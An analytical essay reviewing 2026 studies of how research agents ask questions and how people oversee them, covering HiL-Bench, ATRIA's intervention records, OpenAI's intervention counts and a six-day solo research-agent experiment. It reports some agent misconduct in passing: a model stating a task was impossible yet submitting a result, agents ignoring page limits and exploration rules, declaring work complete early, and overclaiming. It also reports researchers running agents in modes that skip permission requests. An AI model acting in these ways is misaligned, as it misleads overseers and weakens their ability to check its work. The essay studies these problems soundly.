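The simulated colleague in HiL-Bench is never busy or unsure, and it gives exact, correct values immediately. In other ways it is less helpful than a real colleague. It returns at most one answer per question, even if the question covers two blockers, and it treats a broad question as irrelevant, where a person might mention other things the agent should know. It also volunteers nothing, whereas researchers have volunteered corrections to agents in the middle of a project. The model behind the tool sometimes misjudges relevance. In a check against human annotators, it recognised 91 percent of the questions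 that people considered relevant and answered the rest with "irrelevant question". Trinh and colleagues then added further phrasings to the tasks where it did worst.

The gap is large because they kept tasks that models nearly always failed without the hidden information and that at least one model usually passed with it. The fall from 90.7 to 39.3 percent therefore doesn't measure what share of ordinary work fails because an agent didn't ask, since many omissions in ordinary work are harmless or have an obvious default. The selection also doesn't explain why the agents asked so little when they had a tool for asking, an instruction to use it, and no other way to succeed.

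Trinh and colleagues report no scores for human engineers on the same tasks. Engineers might well miss some of the blockers too, so the results can't establish that humans and agents complement each other.

Other researchers have found the same reluctance to ask. DiscoBench, from Tencent and Tsinghua University, contains 211 research questions with ambiguities along the way, such as a description that fits two people. The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching* reports that the best of 11 models answered 43.1 percent correctly when given no hint that the question might be ambiguous. Searching repeatedly often did worse than guessing. This benchmark also uses a language model in place of the user, but it has different tasks and authors, so the finding doesn't depend only on Scale's choices.

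### Newer models

Scores on HiL-Bench have risen quickly. In a later table in Trinh and colleagues' paper, GPT-5.5 has a combined score of 29 percent and a score of 32 percent on software tasks. The software score is more than three times the best among the four original models. By October 2026, Scale Labs listed three much higher scores.

| Model | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.3 |
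| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7 |

The October list doesn't name its measure, but earlier entries in the same ranking match the combined share of tasks passed. If the measure hasn't changed, Muse Wonder passes about as many tasks by asking questions as Claude Opus 4.6 passed with all the answers supplied (Claude's two full-information scores average 79.9). Most of the deficit that Trinh and colleagues found in the spring has disappeared, at least on these tasks.

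It is less clear how far the skill extends beyond these tasks, because Scale has published 200 of the 300, and developers can train on those or on others made the same way. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026), its Muse models ask for clarification when needed and check in before anything important. This is Meta's description of its own product, and the announcement gives no measurements of needless questions.

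### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues had already shown that training on such tasks works. They trained Qwen3 32B, a small model by current standards, using reinforcement learning. In this method, a model tries tasks repeatedly and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. For each kind of task, they trained the model on 120 tasks and tested it on 30 others.

The model earned 0.3 for each question that identified a blocker and lost 0.1 for each one that was irrelevant or repeated. At the end of each task, it also earned the share of blockers it had found. After training, its precision and recall rose on the test tasks, and it passed more of them. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, though by less. Trinh and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learned a general ability to detect what it can't resolve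 alone.

The rewards only lightly discourage a model from asking too much. If a question has a probability q of hitting a new blocker, its average immediate reward is 0.3q − 0.1(1 − q), which is positive whenever q is above one quarter. In a task with four blockers, each new blocker found adds another 0.25 at the end, which lowers the break-even point to about 15 percent, so a model can gain reward on average even if five out of six questions miss. Precision rose in the test, so the model did not simply ask about everything. But every task in HiL-Bench has at least three blockers, so the experiment can't show whether the trained model would refrain from asking when a request is complete.

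ProactiveBench tests whether models that interpret images ask for help when they need it, for instance by hiding an object behind a block that the user could move. According to The Decoder's *AI models would rather guess than ask for help, researchers find*, accuracy was 8.2 percent on hidden objects and 98.3 percent on visible ones. To discourage needless questions, the researchers trained two small models with a reward that was higher for a correct answer than for a request for help. Both then did better than all 22 models originally tested, but still scored under 40 percent.

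The same study gives reason to be cautious about models that seem willing to ask for help. When the researchers replaced sensible requests with absurd ones, such as asking to rewind the video when the task was to interpret a sketch, these models chose the absurd requests just as readily. One model chose them more often, 49 percent of the time compared with 37 percent for the sensible ones.

### Asking well and planning well

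An agent can produce the same wrong plan by asking poor questions or by reasoning poorly. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) separates these two causes with 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles, rostering nurses and blending sweets. The agent receives a request and some outdated records. An operator, played by a person or a language model, knows the current facts but answers only questions about a specific thing, so asking "any other constraints?" gets no useful answer.

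In one task, the agent must plan rides for two vehicles. According to the records, vehicle 1 must be back by 11:40, but today it must be back by 10:00. Vehicle 2 must also be back early, by 10:40. Only vehicle 1's new deadline changes the best plan, though both sound equally important, because vehicle 2's best route already gets it back in time or can be adjusted to do so without making the plan worse.

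Tang and colleagues calculate exactly how much each fact matters. A plan's loss is 1 if nobody could carry it out, and otherwise the fraction by which it falls short of the best possible plan, up to a maximum of 1. The value of knowing a fact h is its regret:

regret(h) = the smallest value, over all plans, of max(loss if h is false, loss if h is true)

An agent that doesn't know whether h holds picks the plan with the least bad worst case, and the regret is how bad that worst case is. If one plan is best whether or not h holds, the regret is zero and the agent gains nothing by asking about h.

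A fact can lower the best possible profit and still have zero regret. In the sweets task, the best possible profit is $2,800. It would be $3,250 if glucose syrup were still at its recorded price, and $5,110 if maltose were. The higher price of glucose syrup doesn't change the best recipe, so an agent that never learns of it earns just as much as one that does. The agent should ask about maltose, because its actual price changes the best recipe.

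Tang and colleagues ran four models, once with the operator and once with every fact supplied at the start. The table covers the first plan each model submitted, before anyone had told it whether the plan would work.

| Model | Unworkable plans when it had to ask | Average loss when it had to ask | Average loss with every fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
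| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

The last column sets a limit on how often the models failed outright with a full brief. An unworkable plan has a loss of 1 and no plan has a loss below 0, so the share of unworkable plans can't exceed the average loss. That allows at most one unworkable plan in 43 for GPT-6.1 Sol, two for Gemini, seven for GLM and eleven for DeepSeek. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 5 to 28 percent, slightly more than these losses permit.)

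By direct count on the smaller tasks, 6.3 percent of DeepSeek's first plans were unworkable when human operators gave it a full brief, and 3.8 percent still were after it revised them. With a simulated operator, 3.0 percent of first plans were unworkable, and none were after revision. In a separate set of runs on 24 tasks, one or two plans failed, depending on the operator.

Full information nearly eliminates failure on small problems and, for GPT-6.1 Sol, on large ones too. The weaker models also have trouble with the planning itself. On 17 of the larger problems, even when given every fact, DeepSeek had an average loss of 0.59 and GLM 0.42, compared with 0.07 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Much of DeepSeek's difficulty would therefore remain even if a person answered every question perfectly.

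The models also did little to pick out the questions that mattered. Before its first plan, GPT-6.1 Sol learned 52 percent of the facts that would change the plan and 41 percent of similar-sounding facts that would not. On the 17 larger problems, its questions were no better aimed than chance, even though it asked about 11 per task. It learned 37 percent of the useful facts and 39 percent of the useless ones. GPT-6.1 Sol is a recent model from the same developer as GPT-6 Astra, so high scores on HiL-Bench may not carry over to work where the hard part is knowing which questions to ask.

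### When the answers come from people

Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions, a kind of evidence HiL-Bench lacks. The people wrote shorter replies than an ordinary simulated operator. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43 percent of their replies rejected it or hinted at a problem but left out the fact that would correct it, compared with 7 percent of the simulated operator's replies.

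The people had the relevant facts and an automatic check of each plan, so they weren't withholding information out of ignorance. They probably behaved as people often do at work, saying "that won't work" and expecting the other side to figure out why. The agent still improved its plans. The share that were unworkable fell from 32.9 percent of first plans to 7.6 percent of last plans with human operators, and from 48.5 to 6.1 percent with the simulated operator. A bare rejection is useful if someone reviews the plan before it is carried out and can tell that it is wrong. The participants could tell because of the automatic check, but an ordinary dispatcher would have to rely on memory and attention. The participants were also not dispatchers.

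An agent that asks poor questions can also recover after a person rejects its plans, which hides the poor questioning in the final results. GLM-5.3 Flash asked fewer than one question per task, and almost none of its first plans worked, but its average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 once the operator began rejecting plans. A reader who saw only the final results would underestimate how much of the work the operator did.

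### Needless questions

Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied the opposite fault, asking when no question is needed. An agent saw three items and an instruction such as "Ship the Sam draft now", and had to reply in one line with either an action or a question. In half of the cases only one item fit the instruction, and in the other half the identical instruction fit more than one. When there was only one draft for Sam, the agent often still asked which draft the user meant.

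Zavattari and colleagues report that the models they studied asked unnecessary questions on 82 to 93 percent of unambiguous requests. They identified these questions with a fixed rule that had access to the correct answer for each request. Human annotators who judged cases without seeing the rule's results agreed almost completely with the rule (Cohen's kappa of 0.90 to 0.97, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

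The measurement is sound, but the choice of models limits what it shows. The experiment needed models that sometimes asked needlessly and sometimes acted, so Zavattari and colleagues excluded any that always did one or the other. They screened thirteen families of models and kept five models, all small and open, the largest with about 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). One of the five, Phi-4, asked needlessly only 36 percent of the time, well below the headline range. Because the models were chosen for sometimes asking needlessly, the percentages don't estimate how often a leading commercial agent does so.

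To study why models ask needless questions, Zavattari and colleagues trained simple detectors on the models' internal activity. In four of the five families, the activity correctly indicated that the request was clear, but the model asked anyway. Altering this signal did not change what the model did. Altering a separate signal, connected with the decision to ask or act, turned 72 to 100 percent of the needless questions into correct actions across the five families. Improving such a model's ability to spot ambiguity would be pointless, because that ability already works. Claude Opus 4.6 made the opposite error when it wrote that a task was impossible but submitted a result anyway. In both cases, recognising whether information is missing seems partly separate from deciding whether to ask.

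Giving the models the kind of instruction a frustrated user might write increased the burden of supervising them. Another fault was that three models repeated questions the user had already answered, in 45 to 67 percent of cases. This was much simpler to fix, and the repetition stopped when Zavattari and colleagues changed the scaffold to show each model its previous question.

### How agents can ask too little and too much

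A single model can ask too little about what it needs to know and too much about irrelevant things, although the two faults can also belong to different models, and the studies did test different ones. On HiL-Bench's software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.7 questions per task, more than the average number of blockers. About three quarters of its questions were irrelevant, and it missed about two thirds of the blockers.

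In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and Denton (2026) removed information from long office and programming tasks, then ran agents on them to see which omissions mattered. Some omissions made the task fail, some led different runs to different outcomes, and some were harmless. An agent should ask about the first kind but not the harmless ones. When Pu and colleagues gave agents a simulated user, the models differed most in how good their questions were, how often they asked unnecessarily, and how often they misread the reply.

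Whether an agent seems to ask too little or too much also depends on how complete its instructions usually are. A hypothetical agent might ask about 60 percent of real omissions and 10 percent of points that are already clear. On a task like those in HiL-Bench, with four omissions and, say, 20 clear points, it would ask 2.4 useful questions and two needless ones on average. It would miss the other 1.6 omissions, so users would most likely complain that it guesses. On routine work with the same 20 clear points per task but only one omission in every five tasks, it would still ask two needless questions per task but only 0.12 useful ones, so about 94 percent of its questions would be needless.

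The agent is the same in both jobs. Making it more willing to ask would help with the first job but hurt the second, and making it less willing would do the reverse. To improve on both, it would have to get better at telling when it needs to ask and when it doesn't. On the larger planning problems, even GPT-6.1 Sol showed almost no ability to do this.

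## What researchers had to tell their agents while building a model

The builders of HiL-Bench decided in advance what each agent would lack, but in ordinary work people learn what an agent is missing only when something goes wrong. The ATRIA team kept a record of such moments while developing Atria Dawn Preview, an AI model for scientific research released in Shanghai on 15 September 2026. The team used AI agents in nearly every part of the model's development, and many of the researchers ran them in coding tools such as Codex and Claude Code. The records describe those agents and are not a test of the finished model.

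### How the developers collected the records

The developers gathered 769 task records from 56 participants. The tasks included writing infrastructure, collecting data, training the model and evaluating it. Participants used AI in 713 of the 739 tasks for which they gave a clear answer (96.5 percent), which left only 26 tasks without AI for comparison.

For each task, participants recalled the difficulty that had mattered most and how it was overcome. Those who had carried out the work also reported who proposed and who chose its goal, its methods and the standard for accepting the result. Other questions covered what happened to the AI's main output and whether participants could have done their own part without AI. Many records lack at least one answer, so the totals below differ.

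The developers also used the agents' logs to count how many actions agents took per human prompt. The figures on difficulties and decisions come from people's answers.

About two thirds of the team are university students, according to ATRIA (2026), so many of the people helping the agents were probably not experienced researchers. They may still have known this project very well.

### How work resumed after a difficulty

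Participants described a difficulty and its outcome for 588 tasks. A person got the work moving again in 447 of them, or 76.0 percent. The other counts in the table are calculated from percentages the developers published.

| How the work resumed | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A person gave context or clarified the requirements | 207 | 35.2% |
| A person diagnosed the problem or changed the method | 204 | 34.7% |
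| A person edited part of the work | 19 | 3.2% |
| A person arranged resources | 13 | 2.2% |
| A person took over | 4 | 0.7% |
| The agent recovered alone | 135 | 23.0% |
| The difficulty stayed unresolved | 6 | 1.0% |

When an agent got stuck, people nearly always gave it information and let it continue. They gave context or a diagnosis in 411 tasks and worked on the output themselves in 23.

In the answers about the AI's output, the ratio of instructions to work done by hand is about four to one, rather than eighteen to one. Participants reported what happened to 627 outputs, of which 354 needed substantial revision. The AI revised 75.4 percent of those after a person's feedback, and a person edited 19.2 percent directly. People probably did a good deal of finishing work by hand that they would not have remembered as a response to a difficulty.

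Takeovers may also have been rare because people could not do the work themselves. In 151 of 455 completed tasks (33.2 percent), participants said they could not have done their own part without AI at the same scope and quality and with the same other resources. These answers came from 27 of the 56 participants, so they don't just reflect a few heavy users. In another 27.3 percent of tasks, participants estimated that their part would have taken more than eight hours without AI. Someone who can't do a task, or can't spare a day for it, has little choice but to explain the problem to the agent again. So the fact that there were only four takeovers is weak evidence that agents could manage everything else once they had the right information.

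### Facts and judgements

The developers interpret the eighteen-to-one ratio as comparing changes in what the agent knew with changes in who did the work. But giving an agent a fact is different from giving it a judgement, and the 411 tasks include both.

Suppose an agent is training a model and the model's test score suddenly jumps. A researcher might tell the agent that the team had switched to an easier test, which is contextual knowledge the agent had no way to work out. Or the researcher might read the same logs as the agent, suspect that test questions had leaked into the training data, and tell the agent to remove them and start again. In that case, the agent already had the evidence but failed to draw the conclusion.

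The team could have put the news about the test into the agent's instructions on Tuesday, but not the diagnosis, because the leak had not happened yet. A full-information condition would therefore remove much of the need for context (35.2 percent of difficulties) but much less of the need for diagnosis (34.7 percent). Agents that lack this kind of judgement can do all the engineering for a research paper and still produce one that experts reject.

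The developers' categories only roughly match this distinction. Their figure for context includes clarified requirements, and people often have to clarify a request because they worded it badly. A good agent might have asked what they meant, but a clearer request would also have prevented the difficulty. The figure for diagnosis includes changes of method, and a researcher can switch methods without finding out why the old one failed.

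Neither category separates common sense from specialist knowledge. A diagnosis could be noticing that a results file is empty, which takes no expertise, or recognising a subtle fault in a training run, which may take years of experience. The records therefore support the view that agents needed people who knew the project or the field, but they can't show how often any sensible adult would have been enough.

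### Who proposed and who chose

People made most of the final decisions, even when an AI proposed the option. Of 567 decisions about methods and parameters, people made the final choice in 85.5 percent, choosing an AI's proposal in 55.4 percent of all decisions and a person's in roughly 30 percent. An AI proposed the option in 64.6 percent, including the 9.2 percent in which it also made the final choice.

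They made it even more often for goals, at 93.4 percent, and somewhat less often for the standards for accepting a result, at 81.9 percent. People chose an AI proposal in only 16.9 percent of decisions about goals, compared with 55.4 percent of decisions about methods. Most of the agents' proposals were variations within a direction a researcher had already set. The developers also found that the same agent explored much more widely when researchers explained their questions, preferences and trade-offs to it.

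People still usually chose the final goal when they needed AI to reach it. They did so in 144 (95.4 percent) of the 151 tasks that participants could not have done without AI. This figure is not exactly comparable with 93.4 percent because the smaller group includes managers as well as people who carried out the work.

The figure of 85.5 percent doesn't measure whether researchers improved the choices they made. A researcher who considers three methods and picks the AI's suggestion counts as having chosen, and so does one who types "yes" without reading. Approving without reading would do no harm if all the AI's proposals were good but would be over-reliance if some were bad, and the figure would be the same either way. To tell these cases apart, the developers would have needed to know which proposals were bad and how many of the bad ones researchers rejected.

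ATRIA also credits its researchers with ruling out weak directions before the team spent resources on them, and with noticing blind spots that the agents shared. Both would be valuable, particularly when a training run is expensive. But the researchers may also have ruled out some good directions. These mistakes would add to the harm rate without anyone noticing, because a team that drops a direction seldom learns whether it would have worked.

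### Lessons that stayed with the researcher

According to the developers, an agent often got past a difficulty because a researcher had diagnosed it, but later tasks needed similar diagnoses. The researcher remembered the lesson and used it the next time, while what the agent had learned stayed in that session or in its records.

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. During a session, the model can use any text in its context, including a researcher's explanation. A new session starts without that text unless the scaffold saves it and adds it back.

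Saved notes work well for simple facts. If a researcher writes down that the team has a new test, any later agent that reads the note will know it. A diagnosis is harder to reuse because the next problem rarely looks the same. An agent with a note about leaked test questions still has to recognise a leak when the evidence is a suspiciously good translation score instead of a jump in mathematics scores. The developers similarly say that notes and workflows help an agent accumulate experience but don't change its basic research ability. They suggest that models may need to absorb experience, for instance by adjusting their parameters while they work.

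A person can therefore correct an agent's error many times without closing the reasoning gap behind it, since even a capable research agent does not retain the corrections. The developers do not report how often researchers repeated a diagnosis, so it is unclear whether they had to explain the same thing every week or only noticed a few irritating cases.

Agents appear to be taking over at least one kind of diagnosis. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), a post about the company's own use of agents, staff say that coding agents are very good at finding faults in its research infrastructure. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal technical support channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that picked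 up the questions.

Infrastructure faults may be unusually easy for agents, because they tend to leave error messages and a repair either works or doesn't. There are fewer clues to why a scientific result is disappointing. The decline also doesn't show how often the agents' advice was right. Still, not long ago researchers took these infrastructure questions to a colleague with local knowledge, so the need for human diagnosis in the Atria Dawn records may not be permanent.

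### More actions for each prompt

From 7 August to 4 September 2026, agents at ATRIA took more and more actions between messages from people. For each of 22 participants, the developers divided the agents' actions over the preceding seven days by the number of prompts the person had written. The median rose from 11.0 to 28.5 actions per prompt.

The developers argue that each human judgement now leads to more agent actions, and they reject the conclusion that the agents had become more than twice as independent. A researcher who writes "train these twelve versions and compare them" makes one decision and sets off hundreds of actions. If researchers used to request the versions one at a time, the ratio rises even though they decide as much as before.

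Other changes could raise it too. An agent might break its work into smaller steps, or people might write longer prompts. The work may also have changed in the weeks before release, with more long evaluations and fewer new designs. Differences between participants grew over the period, which the median doesn't show. The weekly share of difficulties that agents recovered from alone would be a better measure of independence, but the developers report that share only for the whole set of records, at 23.0 percent.

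The higher ratio did make supervision harder. The developers acknowledge that agents now do more work for every human decision than any one researcher could check carefully. Many researchers had also switched their agents to modes that skip requests for permission, so that long runs wouldn't stall. The team had not set a policy on how much authority to give the agents, so researchers did what was convenient. They can't correct a mistake until they notice it, and in these modes that may be after the agent has built a day's work on it.

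### OpenAI's count of interventions

OpenAI, a much larger company, reported in its post that over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. It also said that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex. Fortune (2026) called the post an unusually detailed picture of how far a leading company has automated its research.

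OpenAI assessed the tasks that researchers gave to coding agents with an agentic classifier, an AI agent that sorts cases into categories, rather than relying on the researchers' memories. The analysis groups tasks by the estimated time a person would need, as a proxy for difficulty. It covers only tasks for which OpenAI could find independent evidence of whether the agent had succeeded, and it leaves out those where the classifier was uncertain. The graph of success rates omits any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

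These exclusions could make the figure lower than the rate for research as a whole. It is much harder to establish whether an agent chose a promising research question than whether a program runs, so tasks involving such choices are more likely to be excluded, and people may need to intervene more in those tasks. The post also uses "researcher" broadly, to include project managers and people who build infrastructure. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary, and it doesn't report how often the classifier agrees with human judges or what exactly counts as an intervention.

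Atria Dawn's developers see OpenAI's result as agreeing with theirs. Both results suggest that people still steer agents often, and the different methods make this more believable, since researchers' memory and pride don't affect a classifier in the same way. But the percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 76.0 percent is a share of tasks with a recorded difficulty, where one would expect more help, while OpenAI's "over half" is a share of successful tasks, including those that went smoothly.

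Because OpenAI counts only successes, its figure can't show that interventions caused them. Suppose agents attempt 100 such tasks, and people intervene in 70 of them. If 35 of those 70 succeed, along with 27 of the other 30, then 56 percent of the 62 successes involved an intervention. But tasks with an intervention succeeded 50 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the others. People tend to step in when things are going badly, so they may have rescued many tasks that would otherwise have failed, but the figure would also be 56 percent if they had made no difference.

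### Would the agents have recovered alone?

The Atria Dawn records can't show what human help achieved either, because the developers report no runs without it. Asking participants for only the most important difficulty in each task also inflates the share of recoveries attributed to people. Suppose an agent meets ten errors, fixes nine within minutes, and needs a person for the tenth. The participant remembers the tenth, so the record lists only a difficulty that a person resolved. If every task went this way, people would appear to have made all the recoveries, although agents had made 90 percent of them. Participants probably remember the most serious difficulties, so the records may still be right about where human help mattered most, but they are a poor guide to how often agents needed it. Participants may also have forgotten small hints that saved an agent from trouble, which would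 bias the records the other way.

The developers report no independent grading of the results, so we can't tell from the records how often the researchers' input corrected errors or how often it did harm. The finished work included 95.9 percent of the AI's outputs in some form, but the participants who accepted them were judging work they had directed themselves.

ATRIA also has a commercial, or at least a reputational, interest in this account of its work. Tao Gui, an associate professor at Fudan University and one of the project's leaders, presents the model as a tool that takes over tedious work and leaves scientific judgement to the researcher. The records fit that description. They may still be accurate, but nobody outside the team has checked them. OpenAI's incentives are more mixed. In the same post, it announced that it had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern", a system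 that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Admitting that people intervened in over half of the successful longer tasks makes that achievement look smaller, so the admission is somewhat more credible. But OpenAI is under scrutiny for its agents' conduct, so it also benefits from showing that people remain in charge.

A research team could test the value of its help more directly than a court can test its bail decisions, because the team can copy an agent's session. When an agent gets stuck, the team could save its files and conversation, then let one copy continue alone while a person helps another. Someone who didn't know which copy had been helped would grade both results. Repeating this for a random sample of the times agents got stuck would show how often help was necessary and how often it did harm. Giving a third copy only the missing facts would show how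 much of the benefit came from the information and how much from the person's diagnosis of the problem.

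## Research agents left to work alone

The Atria Dawn records show researchers helping their agents, but not how the agents would have done without help. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) left agents alone with a research question for six days and asked experts to grade the results.

They call the method a shadow evaluation. They take the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, give it to an agent, and ask the paper's authors to review the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't have learned the answer in training and can't find it online, and the reviewers have already spent months on the same question.

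### Six days and two questions

Both questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one of the main AI conferences. One paper was about the personas of language models, the stable patterns in how a model behaves. The agent had to find out whether researchers can break a persona into separate traits, measure them, and control them by changing the model's parameters.

The other was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Its accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the examples it has seen. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but not when the data change harmlessly. The alarm had to work without access to the correct answers for the new data.

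Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different developers. It had $3,000 of credit for running the model, further credit for experiments on GPUs (the chips used to train AI models), its own computer, and full web access. It could check its remaining time and money at any moment and start subagents to do part of the work.

The original authors worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and nobody gave the agents advice on the research after that. People intervened three times, to patch a fault in OpenClaw, to extend the 120-hour deadline by 24 hours, and to ask the agents to rewrite drafts that were too hard to read.

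### Good engineering, rejected papers

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute reviewed and rejected the personas paper, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto did the same with the TabPFN paper.

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
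| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The agents were much better at engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and solved nearly every technical problem alone. For example, when four rented GPU machines kept crashing, the TabPFN agent traced the crashes to a missing directory. Most of the collaborators who made predictions beforehand had wrongly expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors.

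Africa and Nguyen were also impressed by the literature reviews, and they found the agents' first ideas similar to their own. Africa thought one minor result was interesting: a model trained to imitate only the style of a badly behaved model did not go on to misbehave more widely. The agents' trouble began when their first ideas failed, but Africa's highest mark was for originality, so the agent he marked did not simply lack ideas.

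### Where the research went wrong

According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by two of the study's leaders, the team spent more than a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs and identified five failure modes. The agents lacked different things in each.

**Misjudging what is publishable.** The personas agent picked five traits by hand (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical). It measured each trait mainly by counting the model's words that appeared on a list for that trait. Africa objected that this may be circular, since a model trained on cheerful text will naturally use cheerful words. He also saw no principled reason for the choice of traits, and the results did not hold up when the agent tried ten. An outsider with common sense might notice the circularity, but knowing how much evidence a NeurIPS reviewer expects takes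 experience in the field. The agent had read the review form and still misjudged this.

**Uncreative responses to design flaws.** The personas agent had planned to show that trained traits carry over to behaviour it hadn't trained. An early test found no effect, so the agent dropped the claim and used its computing power to confirm the negative result. Later, a fair comparison with a rival way of steering models overturned the paper's main claim. The agent reported this honestly but found no better question. Africa observed that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one." A lack of facts or common sense doesn't explain this well, since the agent needed to invent a stronger experiment. The study's coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become locked into an early belief.

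**Failure to backtrack.** The TabPFN agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left before the original deadline. Instead of going back to look for a seventh, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, which Nguyen called "proof by example". This looks like missing common sense, since almost any adult can see that six failures don't prove a seventh attempt will fail, although choosing a good seventh approach takes expertise. The task may have made things worse by requiring a paper, with no option to report that the agent had got nowhere.

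**Poor sense of time and budget.** The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the two runs spent $1,130 and $1,235, which matches the shares of the $3,000 reported by Kirgis and colleagues. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. It checked the clock often, so it had the facts it needed, but it didn't draw the obvious conclusion that it should keep working. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models have learned from human writing what people can do in an hour, and don't recognise that an agent can edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours.

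**Drift from instructions.** The agents failed to keep using facts they had been given. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Each agent had a credit for one report from refine.ink, the best reviewing tool available to it, but one agent never used its credit. The agents also acknowledged the rules on exploration early on and later ignored them.

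The scaffold may have contributed to the drift. The patch for the OpenClaw fault restarted the agent's session whenever the fault occurred, 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the personas run, and the agent lost some of its context each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because the run with more restarts had the same failures as the other. But two runs on different questions are a weak basis for that conclusion, and OpenAI's experience with ARC-AGI-3 shows that a model can do much worse when its scaffold discards its earlier reasoning.

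### Facts the experts could have supplied

Missing facts explain surprisingly little of this. Nguyen knew from his own research that the internal signals the agent had tried don't work, and he wrote this in his review. If he had told the agent on the first day, it could have skipped those experiments. But it reached the same result by itself within 14 hours, with more than four days left, and then drew the wrong conclusion from it.

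Nguyen also asked why the agent had written its own version of a rival method when the original code was public. Pointing the agent to the code would have made its comparison more convincing, but the paper would still have claimed far more than six failed attempts can show. Africa suggested OCEAN, a standard set of five personality traits, as a principled alternative to the agent's hand-picked ones. The agent could easily have found OCEAN online if it had recognised that its choice needed justification.

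### Criticism from AI reviewers

Each agent could send its paper for review to a subagent that saw only the finished document and a NeurIPS review form, and to three outside AI reviewing tools. Africa and Nguyen later raised many of the faults these reviewers had found. The table compares the human reviews with the subagents' last reviews.

| Paper | Original author | AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | The traits look hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and make the test as easy as possible |
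| Personas | The measure may be circular | A fixed word list may measure the topic instead of verbosity |
| Personas | The writing is dense and heavily hedged | A 40-line block of hedges argues with imaginary reviewers |
| TabPFN | A few failed attempts don't justify the general claim | Six failed statistics don't establish that the approach has no advantage |
| TabPFN | The paper makes no original positive contribution | The methods are off the shelf and largely confirm what was known |

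The last reviews came near the end of the runs, when the agents had little time to act on them, but the subagents had been rejecting drafts long before that. They never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, according to one passage in the paper, or in dozens, according to another. The agents usually responded to serious objections by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, which made the papers more honest but no more interesting. Nguyen praised the TabPFN paper's frankness about its limitations but gave it the lowest possible score.

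So an agent can receive an accurate description of a fault and still not fix it. The last of the four conditions for closing a gap is that the agent uses the input, and here it mostly didn't.

The form of the criticism may be partly responsible. The AI reviewers mixed the most damaging objections with many small ones, and the agents treated them all as similarly important. The reviewers were also too lenient, mostly giving "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an outside tool, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its assessment in their final reports.

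The personas agent did act when a reviewer asked for something specific. After the first blind review gave its paper 3 out of 10, it ran the stronger experiments the reviewer had demanded. An agent may find it much easier to run an experiment the reviewer has specified than to decide how to respond to a complaint that its data are unconvincing. This is one episode, but it fits the contrast between agents' capable engineering and their poor research judgement.

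It is also unclear how good the AI reviewers were. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. To measure the harm rate, Kirgis and colleagues would also have to give the reviewers good papers and count how many they rejected.

### What a person might have added

No run included a person steering the research, so the study can't show that steering would have failed. Besides listing faults, a good supervisor says which one matters most and what to do next. On the second day, Africa could have told the agent to ignore the small complaints, replace the five traits with an established set, and stop measuring them with word lists. He could then have checked the next day whether it had complied.

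The agents might still have handled such advice badly. The study's limited evidence is mixed. When the personas agent was given an extra 24 hours, it ran a nine-hour test of a new method, its boldest move in days, although the test failed. This small outside intervention may have prompted it to explore again. The request for clearer writing was less successful, since the finished papers scored only 1 and 2 out of 4 for clarity. Neither intervention concerned the substance of the research.

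The test with copied sessions that would suit ATRIA's agents would also work here. One copy could receive the AI review, another the human author's review, and a third only the most serious objection from the AI review. If the third copy did as well as the one with the human review, the agents would mainly have needed help setting priorities, which might not require a person.

### A second model and the limits of two papers

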